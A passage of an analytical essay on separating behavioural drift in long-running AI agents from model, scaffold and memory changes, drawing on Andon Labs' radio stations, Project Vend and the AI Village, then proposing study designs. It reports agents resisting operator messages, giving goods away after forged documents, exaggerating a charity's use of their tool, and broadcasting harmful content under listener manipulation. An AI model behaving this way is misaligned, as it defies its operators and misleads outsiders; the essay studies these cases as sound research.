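In May the station got stuck repeating one sentence about "All Blues" by Miles Davis for hours, in a slightly different voice each time. Petersson wrote that the station was broken because Grok 4.3 was "not doing so well". A commenter suspected that the conversation had outgrown the context window and pushed out the system prompt. Petersson, unlike the commenter, can see the logs, which is a reason to give his explanation more weight. The other three stations kept working, but they ran other models, so they don't show how Grok 4.20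 would have behaved on the new scaffold.

### Habits that crossed a swap, and a count that does not fit

Grok 4.20 took over on 11 March with a history full of its predecessor's catchphrases, and it kept using them. This looks like the kind of carry-over that Choi and colleagues measured in shopping tasks. But both models came from xAI and ran with the same prompt in the same loop, so Grok 4.20 might have developed similar phrases even if it had started with an empty history.

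According to Andon Labs, DJ Grok announced "weather is fifty six degrees with clear skies" about every three minutes for 84 days. The post places this after the swap of 11 March, but the post came out only 63 days after the swap, and Grok 4.20 was on air for only about 52 of those days.

An 84-day run that ended by 13 May must have started by about 18 February. If it ended when Grok 4.3 arrived, it started around 7 February. Either way, it began under the earlier model and continued under Grok 4.20, which would make it a second example of a habit that persisted through a model swap. Alternatively, the line did begin after 11 March and the figure of 84 days is wrong.

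The same number appears in the account of DJ Gemini, whose template and sign-off filled roughly 99% of its commentary for 84 days. The number fits there, because counting back 84 days from the end of Gemini 3 Flash on 28 April gives 3 February, and the post says the template had taken over by February. It seems more likely that Andon Labs searched 84 days of logs for both stations, or copied the number from one passage to the other, than that two unrelated habits both lasted exactly 84 days. Until the company clarifies this, the weather line is evidence of extreme repetition but not of how long it lasted or which model started it. A weather tool that kept returning an old reading would also explain why the temperature never changed.

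DJ Claude's politics may also have persisted through a model swap. The Decoder describes the station as apparently more stable since Opus 4.7 replaced Haiku 4.5. But after the swap, a listener in the Hacker News discussion heard a lot of union protest music with commentary, and thought that listeners could easily steer the host towards politics.

Haiku 4.5 had spent its remaining money on protest songs, which stayed in the library, so Opus 4.7 could have played them without sharing its predecessor's views. This resembles the simulated investment fund in *Inherited Goal Drift*, where new models bought profitable stocks but kept the stocks they had inherited. The songs Opus 4.7 bought, and its choices from a neutral library, would be better evidence of its views than the songs it played in May.

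### Everything changed at once in spring

Andon Labs does not date the move to the new scaffold. It says the stations used the old one for "the first months" and the hosts now run on the system behind the company's store and café. The move could have come before, with or just after the model swaps. DJ Gemini's dates leave two days at the end of April without a model. That would have been a convenient time for the move, but this is a guess.

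The order matters because a new scaffold could calm a host even if the model stayed the same. In the old loop, an agent had to write something after every song, even when it had nothing new to say. An agent that can also answer email or work on a sponsorship deal has other things to do and more varied text in its context. If the move to the new scaffold also cleared or summarised the history, it would have removed many of the phrases that the agent had been copying. Any improvement in May could have come from the new models, the new scaffold, the loss of old text or a combination of these.

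The audience changed next. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from ChatGPT, summarises a follow-up that Andon Labs published on 7 July. The hosts had almost no listeners before May, but after the public launch on 14 May thousands arrived, some of them determined to manipulate the hosts, and Andon Labs added telephone access. DJ Grok took a one-dollar payment, treated the payer as a major sponsor and mentioned it 131 times. Listeners talked DJ Gemini into changing languages, and in one episode it broadcast a Nazi marching song before apologising. Andon Labs later paused the Grok station because it had deteriorated so badly.

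Anyone who compared March with June could therefore find evidence for almost any account of how the stations changed. For example, a chart of their income would make it seem that the agents had learned to run a business, although the increase followed the publicity. The stations earned a few hundred dollars in their first five months and about $5,700 in the 54 days from 14 May to 7 July. Petersson wrote in May that most of the income so far had been donations. According to Shimabukuro, the agents still tended to spend what they earned on more songs instead of investing it in a larger audience.

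### How press accounts lost the dates

Most readers learned about the project from news articles, several of which left out information needed to interpret it. The Decoder gives the right models for DJ Claude and dates the arrival of Grok 4.3 to May. But it attributes DJ Gemini's warm first week to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went on air more than four months later. The model that week was Gemini 3 Pro. The names are easy to confuse, and the error makes three models look like one that started well, declined for months and was still on air in May.

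Gizmodo writes that Andon Labs gave control of the stations to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, but the events it then describes are from the winter. Bug says the stations started with the same four models. It also dates DJ Gemini's 229 daily catchphrases to the end of January instead of 14 January. This makes the rise look much slower, and the speed of the rise is some of the best evidence for a feedback loop. Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* cites Gemini's pairing of tragedies with pop songs as an example of the personality it developed, although the model that began doing this was on air for one week.

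Leaving out the model names can mislead just as much. The Indian Express describes the cyclone broadcast and a cheerful thank-you for a $3 donation as the work of a single DJ Gemini. Antena 3's *Patru modele AI și-au făcut propriile posturi de radio*, a Romanian retelling of Petersson's Business Insider interview, says that Gemini at first used so much jargon that it was almost impossible to listen to, and that over time it came to seem the most human of the four. Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro between those two periods, but a reader of the article would conclude that the same agent had matured.

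Andon Labs had published DJ Gemini's dates in a table, so the journalists could have checked them, but its own summary made the mistake easier to make. In the post, Andon Labs introduces the newest models, writes that "the agents have been running for half a year", and then tells each host's story under a single name. The run had lasted five months and three days, and no model on air in May had been there for more than about 15 days of it.

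### Which claims survive

The four stations diverged, but their conditions did not stay identical, and DJ Gemini alone had at least three recognisable styles in five months. This complicates the popular account, in which four models started under identical conditions and developed four personalities. Showing that activism is a trait of Claude, or restraint a trait of GPT, would require several stations per model with the same tools and the same news. One commenter suggested running two separate Claudes to see whether they would become alike, which would be a good start.

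The post supports only a narrow version of the claim that agents deteriorate when left alone for long enough. At two stations, a verbal habit became many times more common with no change of model, in about a week at DJ Gemini's. Self-imitation is the most plausible explanation for DJ Gemini's catchphrase, because the model had worked for 20 days without using it. To test this, Andon Labs could run Gemini 3 Flash twice with the same prompt, tools and song queue, once with the history from 14 January and once with an empty history. If the catchphrase appeared only with the history, it would be drift in the strict sense. Even then, the example would show how quickly an agent can fall into a repetitive style, which has little to do with its values or with running for months.

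DJ Claude comes closest to a change in values, because its activism affected what it bought as well as what it said, and because it objected to its own work. The evidence still shows that an agent running on Haiku 4.5 moved from religious to activist themes during a period of intense news coverage, and later resisted messages telling it to continue. Nobody has tested whether it would have tried to quit without the news, or grown defiant without the encouragement. Haiku 4.5 might also object on its first day if someone asked about its working conditions, because of the prompt's promise of an endless broadcast.

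The claim that newer models solved the problem has the least support. A fair test would run Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 on both scaffolds, with DJ Claude's history from early March in every run. If Opus 4.7 stayed calm on the old scaffold, the new model would explain the improvement. If Haiku 4.5 also calmed down on the new scaffold, much of what listeners heard in the winter would have come from the old scaffold's loop, which required more commentary after every song.

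## What the records of Project Vend and the AI Village allow

Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase, during the first half of 2025. In the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed almost everything about the shop in the meantime, so the profit chart alone can't show whether the agent learned shopkeeping from experience, which would be a welcome kind of drift.

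### From losses to profits

The first Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, chat with customers on Slack and email Andon Labs for help with restocking. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the system prompt, which told the agent that it owned a vending machine and had to make a profit. Customers talked it into many discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss.

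Experience seems to have helped Claudius little in this phase. Anthropic reports that an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

The second phase brought at least seven kinds of change:

| Change | How it could raise profits | Why its effect is hard to isolate |
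|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 replaced by 4.0 and later 4.5 | Better judgement about prices and suppliers | New tools and instructions came in the same phase |
| Purchase costs always visible in the inventory | Fewer sales at a loss | A newer model might have looked the costs up anyway |
| Instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting | More realistic quotes | Claudius also received a browser and better search |
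| Customer records, payment links and reminders | Fewer forgotten or unpaid orders | A newer model may also be harder to cheat |
| A CEO agent, Seymour Cash | Fewer discounts and gifts | The prompts improved and customers tired of haggling |
| A merchandise agent, Clothius | New products with their own margins | Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine |
| Sites in New York and London and a second San Francisco machine | More sales | The profit chart combines all locations |

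Anthropic says the phases were not completely distinct, because the team kept changing the setup throughout. An average for phase two therefore mixes several configurations. The combined profits also don't show whether the original shop improved as much as the total suggests.

### Who deserves the credit

Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of its CEO agent, Seymour Cash, even though the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half after the agent arrived. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and with both the shop gave up the whole price of an item.

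Whether the CEO saved money depends on how common refunds and credits were before, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose the shop had given 100 discounts a month costing $3 each, plus ten refunds and ten credits costing $15 each. The total cost would rise from $600 to $810 after the change. With only two refunds and two credits before, it would fall from $360 to $210. Anthropic's figures are also raw counts, so some of the extra refunds may reflect extra sales.

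The fall in discounts also has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic says better prompts reduced unwise discounts, and its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. An agent that gives in to half of all requests will grant 80% fewer discounts if it receives 80% fewer requests, even if it is just as easy to persuade as before.

Anthropic's claim about procedures has better support. Anthropic counts the instruction to check prices and delivery times among the most effective changes, and reports that quoted prices rose and waits lengthened. One would expect those effects from that instruction, whereas almost any improvement could raise profits. But Claudius needed the new research tools to carry out the checks, and Anthropic says the tools also helped a lot, so the effects should be attributed to the instruction and the tools together.

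The merchandise agent also did well, which Anthropic thinks was partly because it had a clearly separate role. It made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became easier once Andon Labs could engrave them in-house. That part of the improvement came from a machine that would have helped the first Claudius as well.

### Eternal transcendence

Anthropic staff sometimes woke to find that the agents Claudius and Seymour Cash had been chatting all night. In one exchange, a report on sales had turned into messages in capital letters about "eternal transcendence", and the agents congratulated each other on their ultimate achievement. According to the messages, the duration was 12 hours and 47 minutes.

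If nobody altered the configuration overnight, this fits the definition of drift, since each message responded to a growing conversation. But it doesn't show that months of running a shop had changed either agent. Anthropic compares the exchanges to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" in the Claude 4 system card, its safety report on those models. This is a tendency of Claude models to end up in rapturous spiritual talk when they converse with each other at length.

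The first Claudius had no other agent to talk to. Anthropic then added a CEO agent that ran on the same underlying model, and a Slack channel where the two could talk. A count of spiritual vocabulary over the whole project would therefore probably show a rise after the CEO's arrival, and an analyst could mistake that rise for a personality that had developed over months. The channel made the conversations possible, but the spiritual theme probably came from the models, and one night of conversation may have been enough to produce it. Running two new agents for one night, with the same prompts and empty memories, could show whether it is.

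Anthropic reports that more aggressive prompting eventually curbed the habit. This shows that instructions can suppress it, but not that the old instructions caused it. The model also changed from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5 during phase two. Anthropic does not say when the prompts were edited, so the newer model may have contributed to the improvement.

### Both setups in one newsroom

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal tried both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, describes a week with Sonnet 3.7, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash in charge. The whole trial lasted three weeks.

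The first version of Claudius enforced its rules while only a few colleagues could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius until it announced a free-for-all, and another made it stop charging by citing an invented company rule. The second version was also strict at first, but it gave everything away after a journalist produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never happened.

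The customers in the trial had not tired of haggling, and the newer model and the CEO together failed to stop them. Some of the improvement in profits at Anthropic's own office may therefore have depended on colleagues no longer haggling very hard.

The newsroom trial is weaker evidence about which setup was better. The journalists tested the old version first, so they had a week's practice before they met the new one. The new version also changed the model and added a CEO at the same time. Stern mentions no count of discounts for either version and doesn't say whether the second Claudius inherited the first one's memory. Running two machines at the same time, with journalists randomly assigned to one or the other, would have removed the problem of practice. A third machine with Sonnet 4.5 and no CEO would have separated the effects of the two changes.

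Each version of Claudius went from strict to generous while its setup apparently stayed fixed. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have unravelled because its context window filled up, which would make this drift. But the requests also changed, and a forged board decision might have persuaded the second Claudius even on its first morning, when its context was nearly empty. Andon Labs could test this by showing the same documents to a new copy and to one with the full newsroom history.

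### How the AI Village runs

The AI Village has a much longer record. AI Digest, a charity that explains AI capabilities to the public, started it in April 2025 with four agents and the goal of raising money for a charity of their choice. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a group chat with the others. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky) counts 19 models and 16 goals between April and December 2025. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich) describes 27 agents by 2026.

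An agent in the AI Village keeps information between sessions in a memory that it writes itself. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the scaffold encourages the agent after every 40 actions to note what it wants to keep. The agent adds the note to the end of its memory and starts a new session, in which it sees that memory and recent events. When the memory exceeds a maximum length, the agent has to rewrite it in a shorter form. The rewrite also has a minimum length, which an agent in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports as 7,500 characters.

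The rewriting can change what a note means. Gemini 3.1 Pro had noticed that agents were talking in circles on a social network for AI systems, and it listed the threads to avoid. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) shows its memory before and after a rewrite, which turned the list into a defence against "context collapse within the simulation". Because both texts survive, this is unusually direct evidence that history changed under a memory rule. The effect on the agent's behaviour is less certain, because it already meant to avoid the threads before the rewrite and may have continued to do so for a different reason.

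A second case did affect what agents told outsiders. During a project on global poverty in October 2025, the charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection of the agents' benefits checker. Kozobarich reports that the agents treated the reply as proof that the tool was useful and saved it to memory for future outreach. They eventually claimed that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

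The AI Digest timeline shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 joined two days into that project, on the same day that running hours increased, and that Grok 4 left a week later. These changes explain the content of the claim much less well than the memory does. But Tekofsky says the Claude agents generally tend to exaggerate, so a new copy might also have exaggerated the rejection quickly.

The memory rule was different in the first months. In a mid-2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, Binksmith said he believed the agents could add a line after each chat message or computer session. Several other parts of the configuration changed too, and the public accounts date only some of the changes:

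| Change | Date in the public accounts |
|---|---|
| Running time raised from two to three hours a day | 18 July 2025 |
| Running time raised from three to four hours | 22 October 2025 |
| Running time raised to eight hours | After mid-June 2026 |
| Memory notes every 40 actions | Between mid-2025 and May 2026 |
| Instruction against unsolicited messages to people | By early 2026 |
| Tool for requesting approval of outreach | By June 2026 |
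| Extra instructions for Gemini agents | By June 2026 |
| Automatic nudges for idle agents | By May 2026 |

Longer days affect any chart drawn by calendar date. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* puts that agent's average at 176 computer actions an hour, so a 40-action session takes about 14 minutes. A two-hour day therefore contains about nine sessions and an eight-hour day about 35. If the rate of drift per session stayed constant, moving from two-hour to eight-hour days would make drift look four times as fast per week.

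The nudges and extra instructions can make an agent seem to have learned something. Binksmith says that Gemini agents kept making certain mistakes, so the team told them to look up an element's coordinates before clicking and never to make two tool calls at once. If misclicks became rarer afterwards, the instruction would be a more likely cause than practice. An idle agent that returns to work after a nudge has not become more diligent, although the nudge enters its history and may influence it later.

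### Different models, or one agent over time

Most of the Village's findings compare models. Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess matches and 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 8 of each. GPT-5.2 did not tend to abandon goals for spreadsheets, as o3 did. These results suggest that agents from late 2025 outperformed those from the spring, but the Village's average could rise entirely because new agents joined, even if no individual agent changed.

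The Village has an advantage over the radio stations, where a host kept its name when its model changed. A new model usually joins the Village as a new agent, and a retired agent can return with its memory intact. But agents still differ in more than their models. By the time of the chess tournament, Sonnet 3.7 had accumulated eight months of memories, far more than Opus 4.5. By mid-2026 the team also usually put the most capable models in one chat room and the rest in another, so the newest agents shared a room with different agents than the older ones did.

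A simple comparison over time can be badly misleading, even when the goal is the same. The agents raised $1,984 for charity in 2025 and $510 in 2026, a fall of 74%, although the later models were more capable. Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to people being less interested, as they could no longer join the chat and found an AI fundraiser less novel.

She also notes that the 2026 agents promoted the appeal mostly to other AI systems, and links this to the previous week, which they had spent on social networks for agents. That would be drift if the earlier experience caused it, but the outreach rules could also explain it. Under the approval system that Binksmith describes, agents need permission to contact a person but not an AI system outside the Village. If that rule already applied during the fundraiser, other AI systems were easier to contact than people.

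Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better candidate for a claim about one agent. It joined on 24 April 2025 and stayed in the Village under the same model name. In July 2025 it published a plea for help because it believed it was trapped. According to Tekofsky, it was misclicking. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that the agent wrote in 2026 about an intelligent adversary working against it through its computer. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page lists a guest post that presents the agent as a natural case study of "compounding misalignment".

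In Tekofsky's plausible account, the agent recorded interface errors in its memory and so expected the next misclick to be a system fault too. Each new entry could then make another more likely. But the tendency also appeared early, and other Gemini models had strange beliefs about their surroundings. During a chess game, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to think that a tired human was operating its computer and needed coffee. Two outside observers describe both models' personalities in AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. The model's tendency to blame its computer and a memory that preserved its complaints could together have produced the record.

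In June 2026 the team asked the other agents to help Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), in one afternoon the agent ran network tests, found that they contradicted its theory and withdrew it. The model name did not change, so the recovery suggests that the belief depended heavily on the agent's context. It is weaker evidence about how the belief arose. The other agents could also take over its computer on request, and the team intervened when things were bad, so some improvement might have followed anyway. AI Digest uses language models to write its goal summaries and warns that the summaries contain inaccuracies.

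The main limitation, which Tekofsky acknowledges, is that the Village has had one instance of each model with one memory state, so we can't separate the model's own behaviour from the effects of that instance's past. She asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same pattern. Running a few new copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks could answer this, if Google still serves the same version.

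### A second Opus 4.5

AI Digest added a second Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village, in a scaffold based on Claude Code, to find out whether the Village's own scaffold was holding agents back. Binksmith writes that the team noticed no major difference in competence over four months.

This is an informal but useful control. Both agents worked in the same Village during the same months, so differences in the news or in the other agents could not easily have made them differ. They had different scaffolds and presumably different memories. Unless the effects of scaffold and memory cancelled out, neither seems to have changed the agent's competence very much.

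The result doesn't automatically extend to character or values. The team looked for differences in competence and reports no measurements, so it might have missed a moderate gap. The agents could also copy each other through the group chat, which would make them more alike than two isolated copies. Tekofsky reports that when agents competed to play games, they announced which ones they were winning and others switched to them. In repeat runs without shared information, each agent stayed with the first game it found.

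### The month when the human chat closed

At first, viewers could write to the agents, and some influenced them heavily. During a contest to sell merchandise, which began on 26 June 2025, viewers invented market data about a boom in squirrel products, and Gemini 2.5 Pro redesigned its goods to match. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a user then suggested that Claude Opus 4 act as a "dark overlord". It wrote like a villain for days, until Binksmith asked it to stop. A researcher who read only the agent's own messages could mistake this for a spontaneous change of character.

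Binksmith and Tekofsky, who both work on the project, give different dates for the end of this influence. Binksmith writes that all viewers could use the chat from April to August 2025. Tekofsky writes that the team closed it midway through the merchandise contest, which finished in mid-July, and describes July to September as a period without humans in the chat.

The difference matters because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 joined on 18 August. If the older agents became much less distracted in the second half of August, Tekofsky's dates would make the new agents a more likely cause than the chat's closure, because viewers would have been absent for more than a month. By Binksmith's dates, the chat might have closed in the same week that the new agents arrived, so either event could explain the change. An analyst who put the closure in the wrong month could also describe five weeks of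 behaviour influenced by viewers' suggestions as autonomous.

The records also contain smaller discrepancies. The timeline shows o4-mini joining on 22 May 2025 and leaving a day later, while Tekofsky's list has "4o-mini", the usual shorthand for a different OpenAI model. A later copy of Binksmith's guide on the AI Village newsletter gives the running time as eight hours every weekday, but it also keeps the outdated figure of 20 hours a week. Calculating errors per hour from that figure would give twice the true rate.

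### What the released transcripts can settle

AI Digest has made most of the underlying record available to researchers who apply for access. Its *AI Village dataset* contains about 123,000 chat messages, 1.14 million turns of computer use, 165,000 memory entries and the dates of the village-wide goals. It also includes a file of dated changes to prompts, tools, models, memory and the roster. AI Digest tells researchers to read that file before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. Few other public runs come with such advice.

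The disagreement about when the chat closed should take only minutes to resolve, because the data include messages from humans, with names and times, and the last one from an ordinary viewer would show roughly when it closed. Researchers with more time could search Gemini 2.5 Pro's memories for the first mention of an adversary, follow the wording through each rewrite, and compare the dates with the list of changes. If the accusations multiplied while the model's prompt, tools and memory rule stayed the same, the case for drift would be much stronger. The data also include the Claude Code agents' sessions, so researchers could measure whether the two copies of Opus 4.5 differed in honesty or persistence as well as competence.

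The release omits some of what the models read. The scaffold's code is closed, and AI Digest left out the raw logs of model calls, which contain the exact prompts. It may share those logs separately with vetted researchers. A researcher can divide a run into segments with only a dated note of each prompt edit, but repeating an hour of Gemini 2.5 Pro's work with an empty memory also requires the exact wording that surrounded that memory.

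## Study designs that separate drift from configuration change

Operators can best find out why an agent's behaviour changes on the day they change the model, when they still have both models and can copy the agent's memory. Anyone who investigates later has to reconstruct something the operator could have saved that day.

### Two models, two memories

The shop agent's excess discounts rose from 5% to 15% of requests when model B replaced model A on day 30. The owner could have made four copies of the agent that day and blocked their outgoing messages. Two copies would have run model A and two model B. For each model, one copy would have kept the memory accumulated over the 30 days, and the other would have started with a fresh memory containing only the shop's policies and order details. All four would have answered the same test requests, or probes, and the owner would have counted each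 copy's excess discounts.

The table shows three possible results. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Cause of excess discounts | A, fresh | A, accumulated | B, fresh | B, accumulated | Model effect | Memory effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model alone | 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Old notes, but only when B reads them | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5 | 5 | 10 |
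| Accumulated memory under either model | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The shop's log rules out the bottom row, because in that case A would have reached 15% before the swap. The log fits the other two rows equally well, because they differ only in what B does with a fresh memory, and B never worked in the shop without A's notes. If B is misreading old notes, rewriting them may be enough.

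The main effect of the model is B's average rate over both memories minus A's average. The main effect of memory is the average rate with accumulated memory minus the average with fresh memory. The interaction measures how much more the memory changes B than A:

interaction = (B accumulated − B fresh) − (A accumulated − A fresh)

Main effects can be misleading when the interaction is large. In the middle row, both main effects are 5 points, even though the memory does not affect model A and the two models behave identically with a fresh memory.

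A's two copies have the same model, instructions and requests, and differ only in their history. Drift means that this history changed A's behavior, so comparing the copies can show whether A had drifted by day 30, whatever B does.

### How many probes

For two rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of probes each copy needs is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

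This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Rates of 5% and 15% require about 140 probes per copy, or 560 in total. Detecting the 10-point interaction in the middle row takes about 210 per copy, because the chance errors of all four rates add up. Distinguishing 5% from 8% would take more than 1,000 per copy.

The formula assumes independent probes. If the owner asks 14 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question correlate at 0.3, the 140 answers carry only as much information as 38 independent ones. Asking 140 different questions avoids this, and asking every copy the same 140 makes the comparison more precise.

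All these probes use one memory, so they can explain what happened in this shop but not how a month of work affects agents in general. Studying the general effect would require many separately accumulated memories. An empty memory is also an imperfect control, because any long text in the prompt might change the replies. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* controls for this with a neutral memory, which caused little degradation. The shop owner could also test a copy of each model with a neutral memory as long as the accumulated one.

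### Published versions of the test

Choi and colleagues come close to this design by comparing inherited and self-written histories. Their tasks depend on earlier purchases and plans, so they did not include an agent with no history.

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) used a two-by-two design that varied which model wrote a memory and which model read it. Two small open models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, each compressed 48 scripted histories into notes. Each model then answered 160 questions per history from its own notes and from the other model's. Switching to the other model's notes raised accuracy by 9.91 points for one model and lowered it by 13.28 points for the other.

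Both readers did better with the same model's notes, so these results don't conflict. The main effect of the writer is about 11.6 points, and the interaction between writer and reader is only 3.4. Qwen was probably the better writer, since its notes kept 85.6% of the required evidence in a preliminary check, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. Ganz and colleagues found something similar in coding tasks, where keeping the stronger model's history helped the weaker one.

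Goyal and Ray used the variance in 12 separate histories to choose their sample size, and fixed their four main tests before collecting the main results. One test averaged the loss over both directions and did not pass its five-point threshold, because a gain in one direction offset much of the loss in the other. An owner who plans to move from A to B should test that direction alone.

The design also works for upgrades that change more than two things. The developers of a memory system described in *Knowing the Store* (2026) added information to its index and made two changes to the prompt at the same time, then later tested the three changes in combination. The added information raised the score by 0.198 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the prompt changes had effects of +0.013 and −0.019, neither distinguishable from zero. Without that test, the developers might have credited the prompt changes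 with the improvement.

### A pinned copy in parallel

A one-day test can't show effects that take weeks to develop. To measure those, the owner could keep a copy of the agent on model A after day 30 and randomly send half the customers to it. With 40 requests a day, each half would reach 140 requests in a week. If a bargain-hunting website sent more hagglers to the shop, they would affect both halves and so would not produce a gap between them.

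The gap measures the effect of the swap, including the effect of what each model later writes in its notes. To measure drift, the owner needs another copy of A whose memory is reset every night to its state on day 30. If the copy with the growing memory starts to grant more discounts than the copy with the reset memory, the difference is drift. Both copies count as controls only if their configuration stays fixed, and keeping the same model name is not enough to ensure that.

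Owners who don't want two agents negotiating with real customers can send the copy duplicates of all requests and discard its replies. But then only the first message of each conversation gives a fair comparison, because after that the customer answers the live agent, and the copy's memory records promises that no customer received.

Running only one copy of an agent per condition is also a problem, because identical copies can diverge by chance. If two copies in condition A would diverge this way, a difference between A and B may be only weak evidence that the conditions had different effects. Running two copies in each condition would give at least a rough idea of how far identical agents diverge. The second Claude Opus 4.5 in the AI Village is a useful check for this reason, although it also had a different scaffold.

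### Replaying saved states

Replay takes less compute because the copy runs only when someone has a question. The operator saves the agent's state at intervals, restores it later and lets it continue under a chosen configuration. If the shop owner had saved the memory on days 0, 10, 20 and 30, model A could answer the same probes with each saved memory. A rate that rose from the day 0 memory to the day 30 memory would be evidence of drift, since the model and the probes would be identical every time.

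Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose such a test as a standard for claims about history. They object to the common practice of having a judge read a finished transcript and name the cause of a failure, because a judge can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanied it. Under their standard, a researcher restores a saved state, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. The researcher could repair an old error, insert one, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different speaker.

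The researcher also has to show that the restored agent behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent that used no language model, in an environment where tools failed at random. They restored five copies from each of 24 saved states. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so the copies all differed from the live run in the same way. Once the researchers saved the position too, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states.

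The differences never affected the final score in that experiment, and nobody knows how much such errors would alter a language model's behaviour. The experiment still shows that agreement among copies is not enough. At least one replay has to continue the original run unchanged, so the researcher can compare it with how the original run actually continued.

A saved state can also leave out running processes and open tool sessions. In *RippleCP* (2026), the coding agents' checkpoints contain the files and the transcript but neither of these. A shop agent restored from such a checkpoint might be logged out of the order system, and its replies could change for that reason alone.

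Language models add randomness of their own, so replays can differ even when nothing is changed. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) studies agents in a game of deception by replaying each day of play with one player's speeches reworded. It also runs every replay twice without rewording to measure the model's ordinary variation. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies the same idea to single actions by replacing a suspect action and comparing the outcome with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action after the same restoration.

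Developers already use simple replays before an upgrade. OpenAI describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the candidate model write a new one. After the release, the company can compare its forecasts from these replays with real traffic. Khraishi and colleagues recommend a similar check before any model switch. In the shop, such a replay would show how model B behaves with model A's history. To learn whether that history mattered, developers would also have to replay B with a fresh memory.

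Changing the memory also leaves the effects of A's past actions in place. If the owner deletes A's notes about generous exceptions, customers still hold the discount codes that A sent them. The replay then measures the effect of the notes when those codes have already been sent. To include the codes in the comparison, the owner would have to start from a state saved before A sent them.

### Changing agents at different times

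An operator with several similar agents can avoid building copies by changing their models on different dates. Suppose four separate shops start their agents on the same day and move from model A to model B on days 20, 30, 40 and 50, in random order. If the new model causes excess discounts, each shop's rate of excess discounts should rise on its own switching date, whereas an outside event that reaches every shop should raise the rates together.

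Drawing lots also allows a simple significance test. There are 24 ways to assign four shops to four dates. If the rises match the actual assignment better than any of the other 23, the probability of a match that good by chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%. With three shops it would be 1 in 6, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence.

If all the agents start on the same day, their memories are always the same age, so the operator can't distinguish drift from an outside event. Starting the agents a few weeks apart would help, because a change 40 days into each run would then point to the accumulated history, while a change on the same calendar day would point to an outside event.

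The shops must not share notes or a chat channel, since the first agent to switch could influence the others. Delays can also blur the pattern. If old notes delay B's effect by ten days, the rises will come ten days after the switching dates.

### Changing back

The simplest test for a single agent is to undo the change and see whether the old behaviour returns. If the shop goes back to model A on day 60 and excess discounts immediately fall to 5%, model B was very probably involved. The evidence is stronger if the owner repeats the switch on dates chosen in advance, since an outside event is unlikely to come and go on the same schedule.

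A rate that stays at 15% is harder to interpret. Suppose the notes last 20 days and A also follows whichever practice most of them support. On day 60 all the notes come from B, so A will keep granting excess discounts for about ten days, until most of the notes are its own. An owner who checked after a week would wrongly conclude that the model made no difference.

The owner can deal with this by waiting until the old notes expire, which works only if the memory rules delete them. Alternatively, the owner can run one copy of A with the current memory and another with the memory saved on day 30. If only the copy with the current memory still grants excess discounts, the effect has carried over through what B wrote.

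Choi and colleagues show how strong carry-over between models can be. They divided each shopping task into four blocks and alternated between a small and a larger Qwen model. The agents completed 23.5% of the later sessions successfully when the small model went first and 45.6% when the larger one did, even though going first left the larger model with only one of the three remaining blocks, rather than two. Some of this gap probably reflects bad early purchases rather than copied habits, but an analyst who compared the models block by block would have badly misjudged both.

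Earlier work can still affect an agent after it moves to a different kind of task. *Shachi* (2025) moved GPT-4o-mini agents from a simulated social network and a simulated economy to a test of cognitive biases. Agents that kept their memories showed different biases depending on which environment they had come from.

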